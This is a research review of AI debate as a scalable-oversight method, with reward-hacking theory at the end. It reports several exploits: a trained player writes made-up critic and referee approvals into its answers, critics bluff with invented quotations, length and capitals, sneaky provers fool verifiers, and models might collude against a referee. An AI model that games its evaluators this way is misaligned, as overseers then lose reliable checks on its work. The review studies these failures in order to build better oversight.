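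Khan and colleagues found that much of the benefit of debate came from the quotations. Referees became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote. They did better with quotations alone than with both, because the arguments gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead them. These experiments show that debaters can select useful evidence, but provide much less support for the idea that argument helps a referee reason.

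Hidden information also has an obvious remedy in giving the referee the text, but that isn't always practical. If a player has read thousands of documents during a long task, a referee may not have time to read them all, so a critic that quotes the right passage would be valuable. In the human debates, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. But quotations help only if there is some way to confirm that they are genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without one, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

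### When the referee can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a much wider range of tasks, nine in all, with 128 questions from each. This Google DeepMind study came two years before the company's experiment with training players on mathematics. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the referee could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the referee saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the referees ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

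On the tasks with a hidden article, referees did better with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone, except for Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. Every model did best when given the article.

On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over the referee answering alone mostly disappeared.

| Referee | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
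|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Debate can beat consultancy without helping the referee. Suppose a referee is right 80% of the time alone, 65% of the time after consultancy and 80% of the time after debate. Debate beats consultancy by 15 percentage points, but the referee does no better than it did alone. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

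They therefore also tested letting the model defend the answer it favoured, which is closer to how a player behaves in training. In this "open" consultancy, referees tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, referees caught many more of the wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

The value of this trade depends on how often the player is right. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the model's favoured answer was right 84% of the time. If debate raised a referee's accuracy by 20 points on the wrong answers and lowered it by 4 points on the right ones, its overall accuracy would barely change. A developer who worries more about false positives might still prefer the debate.

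The study also includes examples of a referee failing to use a good argument. The researchers read 12 debates on a logic task in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had given the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the referee had made a logical error of its own, often even though the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the referees' training is partly responsible, since developers mostly train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. They suggest that some training in judging might help.

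### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some referees and not others. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the referee saw the whole problem. The player wrote a solution, and a critic, which was the same model, stated whether it agreed. Both then made their case over two rounds, and the referee decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition, the player defended its solution without a critic.

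The table gives the change in the referee's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The last two columns show how often the referee did some checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Player and critic | Referee | Gap in solve rate (points) | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Checks in consultancy | Checks in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
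| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. With a simpler prompt, the referee in the larger Qwen pair did better under consultancy, and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this as the more reliable estimate.

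The difference in solve rates between referee and player doesn't explain which referees gained from debate. It is almost identical for the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, yet of those two referees, debate helped only Qwen. Gemini 3 Flash was 50 points behind its player and still gained 14 points.

Most of the improvement came from referees accepting fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points for the three pairings that improved. These must be percentages of all verdicts, because the same fall among wrong answers alone would be too small to produce such large gains in macro-F1. About 26% of the player's solutions were wrong in the larger Qwen pair, so the referee stopped accepting more than a quarter of those wrong solutions.

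Macro-F1 can also rise just because a referee accepts fewer answers. If 60% of the answers are right, a referee that accepts everything scores 0.38, while one that decides by coin toss scores 0.49, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy made referees more likely to agree with the player, so part of debate's advantage could have come from undoing that. But referees that had only become stricter would also have rejected more correct answers. The number of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same, so they seem to have judged better.

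### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold together.

First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the referee is when it sees the answer without any arguments. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic's macro-F1 was level with the referee's or slightly below it. The models in those pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

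The second is that the referee must treat what the critic says as a claim to check. To measure this, the researchers applied a questionnaire to the referees' written verdicts, asking, for example, whether the referee had worked anything out for itself. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, a referee that checks will trace the program on that input, while one that doesn't will just report that the critic found a failure. Once a critic joined in, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B checked much less often and mostly summarised what each side had said.

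The evidence is better for the first condition than for the second. In each of these five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show that checking matters on its own. When the critic is no better than the referee, neither checking its claims nor copying its verdict would help much.

In the three pairings where the referee improved, its macro-F1 also came within 3 points of the critic's. A referee that checked every claim carefully could produce that result, but so could one that mostly adopted the critic's verdict. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a pairing in which the critic is clearly better and the referee doesn't check the claims.

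There are also only five pairings, so a measure unrelated to whether debate helps would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the two failures lowest, and the researchers considered more than one measure. They describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits their experiments.

### One objection is enough

Rebuttals made no measurable difference when Elasky and colleagues compared the full debates with a version in which the referee saw only the solution and the critic's first response. In the pairings where debate helped, the referee gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases, and the difference in macro-F1 was within the range of chance. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit of debate by asking a critic to check each answer once, which takes much less computation. Adding a second consultant to argue for the answer didn't close the gap to debate in the two programming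 pairings where this was tested.

Earlier studies also found no clear benefit from longer debates. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Khan and colleagues found that weaker referees, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady.

This is awkward for the theory of debate, in which later rounds narrow a dispute to one point that the referee can settle. But no rule forced the debaters in these experiments to narrow the dispute, and one good objection may have been enough to settle many of the questions. So the results are weak evidence about how well the theoretical protocols would work on problems that need many steps. Elasky and colleagues also caution that rebuttals could still be useful in training, which they did not test.

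### Is a critic that can agree really an opponent?

A more basic objection to the experiment is that its critic was free to agree with the player, whereas in OpenAI's original proposal each side tries to win. The critic's role was therefore closer to giving a second opinion than to debating. The gains show that a weak referee can benefit from a stronger model's honest assessment, but not that it could judge well when a strong model is trying to mislead it.

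Elasky and colleagues let both models say what they believe, which makes the comparison fairer. Forcing a model to defend a position it thinks is false can make consultancy look artificially bad, and a critic that has to attack every answer would have to invent flaws in the correct ones. But this design doesn't test the hardest case, where a model argues for an answer it believes is false.

It also raises the question of why a developer would need the weaker referee at all. If the critic is honest and judges better than the referee, its verdict could serve as the reward. The usual answer is that developers don't trust a strong model to grade copies of itself, so they want a weaker but more trusted model to have the final say. That arrangement depends on the referee checking the critic's claims, because a referee that copies an untrustworthy critic offers no protection.

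The critic and the player were also copies of one model, and the referee always came from the same developer, so all three may have tended to miss some of the same errors. Critics mostly erred by accepting wrong answers and seldom invented flaws in correct ones. This suggests that the critic often missed the errors that the player had missed.

### People and models reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues compared human referees with model referees on factual claims. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each referee chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

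| Referee | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant, though the drop in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy came close (p = 0.068). Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. It also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, so reading arguments of either kind seems to have made that model a worse judge.

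The human result is encouraging, but the 16-point gain makes it sound more impressive than it is. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had just confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. The final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above chance. A second group of people, who read debates before discussing them together, also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this change was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

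Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the referee lacks, which could explain why it helped people more than models. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models started with high accuracy and had little to gain. The people hadn't encountered most of the facts, so their task was much more like the experiments with hidden stories, even though nobody had hidden anything.

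The study also tested models that had been told to hold a true or false belief about the topic. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate mostly reinforced the assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among referees with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under a false belief improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompts told the models both to answer from their assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the models may have kept their beliefs partly because they were following instructions.

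*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) had earlier studied the same question with people and models whose starting beliefs were either mainstream or sceptical. According to Carro and colleagues, people in that study gained less from debate but also started out more accurate. The two studies disagree more about models. In the earlier study, model referees given human-like personas outperformed both people and ordinary models, and debate did better than consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' study, models with assigned beliefs were only about as accurate as people, and with Claude Sonnet 4 debate did no better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues think the difference may come from how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model already knows. If so, the persona results from both studies are weak evidence of how an ordinary model referee would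 behave.

### Does a referee need a minimum ability?

The weakest models' results fit well with the idea that debate helps only referees above some minimum level of ability. Gemma 7B gained nothing from debates even when the debaters could quote an article it hadn't seen, and when nothing was hidden from it, it did worse with debate than alone. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to about chance. Qwen3-4B also gained nothing, and it often failed to check the critic's claims.

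That minimum seems to be the ability to follow and test a specific objection. It can't be the ability to solve the problem, because Gemini 3 Flash solved one in eight of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and benefited a great deal, while Qwen3-4B solved more than half of its programming problems and didn't benefit. Testing an objection may be much easier on some tasks than on others. In a puzzle, a critic can point to a single coloured cell that breaks a proposed rule, and the referee only has to look at it. But to confirm that a program fails on a certain input, the referee may have to trace dozens of steps without a mistake.

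Other referees failed to improve because they had little to learn. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, and gpt-oss-20B was already about as good as its critic at judging the answers. Carro and colleagues therefore suggest that debate may work best when the referee is weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the capability gap directly.

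Their own results fit the idea only loosely, because a single scale of ability can't account for all of them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started within half a point of each other, but debate then helped the first and apparently hurt the second. The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit. But GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should be closer still. People were presumably the furthest behind the debaters and gained the most, probably because they were missing facts.

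Kenton and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on whether the required minimum rises as players improve, because they kept the referee fixed and changed the debaters. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts when the referee couldn't see the article, and made little difference when it could see everything. So better arguments didn't overwhelm the referee, at least over that range. But the debaters' developers had trained them to be honest, which may have handicapped the side defending the wrong answer, and none had been rewarded in training for winning.

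## Does training players to oppose each other protect a weaker referee?

Training a critic against the player can protect a weaker referee, at least in competition mathematics. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the critic stopped the player's accuracy from falling and raised its peak by about 2 percentage points. But this worked only while a word limit restrained the critic, which learned to exploit the referee without it.

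### Early training experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about a story that the referee couldn't read. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and training favoured the speeches that left the referee most confident in the speaker's side. After training, the referee's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same referee brought no such gain.

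After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. The consultants quoted fewer, though that trend was barely significant. Debaters that did well with the training referee also did well when GPT-4o was the referee (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuades one referee.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The referee was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% when it read speeches for both sides whose writers hadn't seen each other's arguments. The referee was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model than the debaters, so its only disadvantage was not having the story. Because Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, they couldn't test whether debate teaches a player to give better answers.

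Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the referee as well as the players. A "helpful" player learned to write correct solutions that a small referee would accept, and a "sneaky" player learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it. The referee was trained to tell the two apart, so it could learn from solutions that had fooled it. Over training, the helpful player became more accurate and the referee became harder to fool.

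People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful player's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky player's, so tricks learned against a small referee can work on people too. A player trained this way is also less accurate than one trained only to be correct. To avoid this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training a second model to rewrite finished solutions in a form that is easier to check. With either method, training the referee to predict correctness requires gold labels, which developers don't have for the tasks where they most need a model referee.

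### The game that Google DeepMind trained

Kenton and colleagues kept their referee frozen, used no gold labels in the debate training and let the player choose its own answer. One model played both the player and the critic, under different prompts. As the player, it reasoned privately and wrote a solution. As the critic, it read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The referee, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the final answer was right.

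The referee gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. The player's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the player, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

Because the two rewards always add up to 1, a trick that raises the player's reward by 0.1 lowers the critic's by 0.1. Training therefore rewards the critic for finding ways to counter the trick. When a player trains alone, nothing in the training counters such tricks.

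The model learned to write solutions from about half of each training batch and to criticise them from the other half. Kenton and colleagues explain in their post about the work that a developer would deploy only the player's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they don't mind if the critic lies as long as the player's answers are correct.

### A slightly higher peak and a much steadier one

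The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on held-out problems. The referee solved 66.7% of these problems itself.

| Source of the player's reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Referee, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Referee, with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Gold labels | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the distance between the single player's peak and the peak with gold labels:

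performance gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

If you measure from the referee's own score instead, as in the earlier weak-to-strong comparison, the player recovered 56% of the gap without a critic and 76% with one.

The 45% is rough because it depends on a single run with gold labels. The share would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

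They consider it more important that accuracy stays near its peak than that the peak is high. Without a critic, the player's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the referee's MCC held steady for much longer.

A developer gets the single player's 72.6% only by stopping training at the right moment, and Kenton and colleagues needed gold labels to find that moment. A developer without gold labels would see the reward still climbing and would probably keep training. With a critic, stopping at almost any point after the plateau begins gives close to the best accuracy. The critic's practical benefit could therefore be much larger than 2 points on a task without gold labels.

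Gentler training may explain part of this steadiness. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates and used only half of each batch to train the player's solutions. The three single-player runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how a slower run without a critic would have turned out.

Some evidence suggests that the debate runs weren't simply slow to decline. When earlier and later versions of the two roles played each other, the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the player at about 40%. A single-player run at the lower learning rate would settle the question more directly.

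### What the player learned without a critic

The single player learned to write the referee's approval into its own answer by inserting comments that impersonated the referee or an absent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the referee's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters, one at a time and in order, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The player assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. Under that assumption, any of the first seven letters could be left underneath it, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possible orders.

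The secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters are left to type, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of leftover letters gives 704. The player answered 128, and its solution went on to include made-up remarks from a critic who could find no flaws and a referee who found the logic clean. The real referee restated the player's argument at length and accepted the answer.

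When Kenton and colleagues included a critic in training, they didn't see the same behaviour in the later stages, although the player still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the player found a minimum by using a value that no positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the referee rejected the answer.

The researchers say they don't fully understand why debate helped. Perhaps pretending a critic has approved an answer stops working when a real critic is there to object.

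They also found that exploitation carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Gold-label training raised reward much more on the training problems than on held-out ones, while training under the referee produced a smaller difference. The contrast grew when they used only a fifth of the training data. They suggest that a trick that fools the referee may work on any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could do a lot of damage.

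### A weaker referee and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the referee by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the player exploited it sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the referee's MCC, and letting the player reply to the critic slowed it further. The three setups ranked in the same order on the player's accuracy.

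With the rebuttal, the player trained under the weakened referee was nearly as accurate as the one trained under the normal referee with only a critic. The weakened referee's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. In preliminary experiments, the rebuttal did not help under the normal referee, because the critic alone had already kept that referee's judgement steady.

In these debates, the critic often bluffed by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the player had misread the question. The player responded with bold type, capitals and accusations. Yet the referee paid more attention to the mathematics than it had when only the critic replied, perhaps because the two sides' bluffs partly cancelled out.

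The researchers also tried telling the player to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training on the referee's verdicts overrode the instruction, and the player reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The same happened when they also told the critic to mislead the weakened referee, though the referee then judged less accurately. They call this a mild test. Overriding an instruction in a prompt may be much easier than removing a tendency a model has learned.

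Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the referee. They plan to start with models that don't collude and train them in a way that gives them no reason to begin.

### When the critic exploits the referee

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the referee's bias towards long arguments. It wrote longer and longer critiques, won on almost every problem and caused the player's accuracy to collapse. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads players to exploit the referee by default, unless developers restrict the players.

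The word limit reduced the problem but didn't make the critic honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming them earned less reward. It used capitals, claimed the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, and demanded that the referee reject it.

A simple model shows when the two sides' tricks cancel out. Suppose the referee's log-odds of accepting an answer depend on the evidence and on how hard each side pushes, regardless of the truth:

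logit(acceptance rate) = evidence + player's push − critic's push

Let the evidence be worth +1.5 for a right answer and −1.5 for a wrong one.

| Stronger push | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player, by 5 | Almost 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Neither | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| Critic, by 2 | 38% | 3% | 35 |
| Critic, by 5 | 3% | Almost 0% | 3 |

When the two sides' pushes are equal, only the evidence affects the referee's votes. When either side's push is much stronger, right and wrong answers earn almost the same reward, so the player learns little from that reward. In the last row, about four out of five right answers would get none of the referee's eight votes.

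In this model neither role has a built-in advantage, but in the actual game the critic does. It sees the solution before it writes, so it can choose the attack that best suits it, while the player has to write something that will stand up to any attack. Kenton and colleagues believe this explains why the critic dominated. The word limit handicaps the critic, but it can also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

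It is also unclear how a developer would set the handicap on a task without gold labels. A critic that wins nearly every debate is an obvious warning sign, but if the critic wins 40% of the time, the developer can't tell whether 40% of the answers are wrong or the critic is bluffing.

The model doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed, since an overwhelming critic should only stall the player's learning. Perhaps the few votes still available went to answers that were persuasive for some other reason. Using one model for both roles may also have let the critic's training interfere with the player's.

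The third row describes a milder case, in which the critic misleads the referee but the player still improves. The referee rejects most right answers but still rewards them far more than wrong ones. Something like this happened in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker referee. The player's accuracy rose throughout, and in these runs it did better with a critic than without one. But the referee rejected more and more correct answers, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language.

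In a longer version of their game, the critic went last. It learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in the final turn, when the player could no longer reply. The critic couldn't do this in Google DeepMind's version with a rebuttal, because the player went last.

Wells and colleagues' results came from one random seed, so the differences between their training methods could be chance. Kenton and colleagues add that the player could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues held it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Still, the two experiments used different models, and both produced critics that exploited the referee. This harmed the player more in one experiment than in the other.

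An obvious remedy is to reward the critic for leading the referee to the right verdict, but this requires gold labels, and Kenton and colleagues' critic was slow to learn it. The task was harder than ordinary debate, where the critic only attacks solutions, because this critic also had to defend correct ones. The researchers think this difficulty limits how much debate can achieve.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

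Training a critic is expensive and creates the risk of exploitation. Kenton and colleagues still concluded that the critic has to train alongside the player, because frozen critics, which don't learn, did no better than no critic in their preliminary experiments. But a 2026 experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from a stronger critic.

The group used best-of-n selection as a low-compute substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker Qwen model judged every pair. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers favoured the critiques that most lowered the referee's score. To imitate a trained player, they favoured the answers that scored best after those critiques. This let them increase the selection pressure on either role separately.

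On programming questions, selecting the answers the referee scored highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on abstract puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting the harshest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the referee's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest usually added little.

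Harsher critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions because they were more likely to contain an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the best critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting harsher critiques reduced accuracy. This is a small practical version of the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the critic can't locate the flaw.

In one case, the program had to work out how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point on a star with N arms of length M. It used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which is wrong. After a critique that contained no counterexample, the referee gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique used the example of two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6 but the true answer, according to the critique, is 4. With that critique, the referee's estimate fell to zero.

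The formula does fail on that input, but the critique's answer is also wrong. The first move reaches one of the two ends. Each pair of moves after that has a 50% chance of reaching the other end, so getting there takes another four moves on average, for a total of five. The referee reached the right verdict without catching the critic's mistake. It answered with a single word and had no room to work through the problem.

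Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions and doesn't regard its result as conclusive. Selection also happens separately for each question, while training can reinforce a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the referee. A frozen critic may do well against a player that has had no chance to learn its weaknesses, then become less useful as training continues.

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific point on which the player's answer is likely to fail, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An outside checker then tests that point. The critic earns a reward only if the failure is real, so it gains nothing from length or strong language.

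The programming experiment compared a frozen critic with one that kept training. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the player learned to avoid what that critic tested for. The share for the critic that kept training stayed above 39%. Its player also scored slightly higher on a standard test at the end, with 93.3% against 92.1% for the frozen critic's player. The starting score was 91.5%.

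The comparison on biographies was less clear-cut. A 4-billion-parameter player wrote slightly more accurate biographies when paired with the frozen critic (82.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 81.7% with the trained critic), but partly because it stated fewer facts. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while those written with the trained critic contained 21.6.

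Checking only the critic's chosen point was also more efficient than checking every fact. With an 8-billion-parameter player, this method used about 77,000 checks and produced biographies that were 88.9% accurate, compared with about 439,000 checks and 86.7% accuracy when every fact was checked.

These results depended on a reliable checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced its findings with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training (60.7% compared with 61.9%). The checker could compare a biography's claims with Wikipedia, which is much more dependable than a weak model's opinion of an argument. Many tasks have no such checker, and if a language model has to decide whether the critic's point is correct, the critic may again learn to win with points that only sound right.

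## Must every imperfect referee be exploited in the end?

Nobody has proved that enough training will lead a player to exploit every imperfect referee. The theorems show only that almost any imperfect reward can be raised in some way that makes the answers worse. Whether this happens in training depends on which answers the player can write, how strongly training optimizes the reward, and what kind of errors the referee makes.

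### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a referee scores plain correct answers 0.8, plain wrong answers 0.3 and convincing wrong answers 0.9. A player that can write only plain answers scores highest by being right, so training pushes it towards correct answers. The referee's error about convincing wrong answers does no harm because the player never writes one.

A more capable player can write all three kinds. Its highest-scoring answer is wrong, so training drives it away from the truth. The referee is the same in both cases, but the second player is capable enough to exploit an error that was harmless with the first.

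This doesn't happen all at once. Suppose the second player starts with 30% correct answers, 69% plain wrong ones and 1% convincing wrong ones. If training subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, the ideal result follows a simple formula:

new share = old share × e^(k × score), rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%

Here k is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty, so a larger k means more optimisation pressure.

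| k | Correct | Plain wrong | Convincing wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 80% | 15% | 4% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 8% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.82 |
| 34 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.85 |
| 60 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 0.89 |

Accuracy rises and then falls while the score keeps rising, as in the overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured. At first, correct answers and convincing wrong answers both replace plainly wrong ones, and most of the replacements are correct. Once the plainly wrong answers are gone, convincing wrong answers can only become more common by replacing correct ones.

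Making the player more capable doesn't always make things worse. If it could also write convincing correct answers that scored 0.95, strong enough training would push it back towards giving them. The outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring answer it can write is correct.

### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy is a player's whole pattern of behaviour, including how often it gives each answer. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, A and B, in opposite orders:

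true reward of A > true reward of B, but referee's reward for A < referee's reward for B

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that has room for small changes in every direction. On such a set, a pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. The set of all randomised policies and the set of policies that score within a small margin of the best possible both have this room. Language models generate text partly at random, so the theorem applies to them if its other assumptions hold, such as a finite number of situations and actions.

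*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains this geometrically. Each reward rises when the policy changes in certain directions. Unless those directions are always the same for both rewards, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The paper uses this idea to extend the theorem to agents that plan using flawed predictions of how their environment will respond.

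Hackability is a very low bar, though. Suppose a referee scores correct answers 0.8, neat wrong answers 0.5 and sloppy wrong answers 0.3. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, so full optimisation leads to the truth. The pair of rewards is still hackable:

| Policy | Correct | Neat wrong | Sloppy wrong | Referee's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.55 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.62 |

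Policy B is right less often than policy A but scores higher. A player might move from A to B during training and lose some accuracy for a while, but further training would still lead it to the correct answers.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) says the conditions for a reward to be unhackable are clearly too restrictive. It argues that a better definition would first establish whether the imperfect reward was a reasonable stand-in for the true one, and then set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

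Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that the definition also counts cases where the imperfect reward undervalues excellent behaviour. A robot could do far more good by solving climate change than by washing dishes, but it is very unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes, so a reward that undervalues solving climate change does no harm.

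### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied rewards that omit something the designer values. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, variety of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four amounts. Attention and screen space are limited, which they model by capping the sum of the squares of the amounts at 100. The designer rewards only ad revenue and engagement quality, since well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure.

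Suppose the system starts with plenty of variety and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first trades are worth making because giving up a little variety frees enough resources for a lot more revenue, but later trades lose more value than they add. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss whichever two of the four attributes the reward included.

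Their theorem goes further. For any level of true value, however low, optimising a fixed reward that omits something valued will eventually bring the true value down to that level or below. This requires three conditions:

- The agent keeps optimising until the reward is as high as it can go.
- Moving too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is usually true when each extra unit of something is worth less or costs more than the last.
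- At least one of the omitted things can become bad enough.

The table has a floor at zero, which breaks the third condition and stops the true total at 14.1. Mathematics problems have a similar floor, since an answer can't be worse than wrong. But optimisation can still do harm above such a floor. For instance, in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, rubrics that mostly rewarded including things made answers more complete but less correct and less concise.

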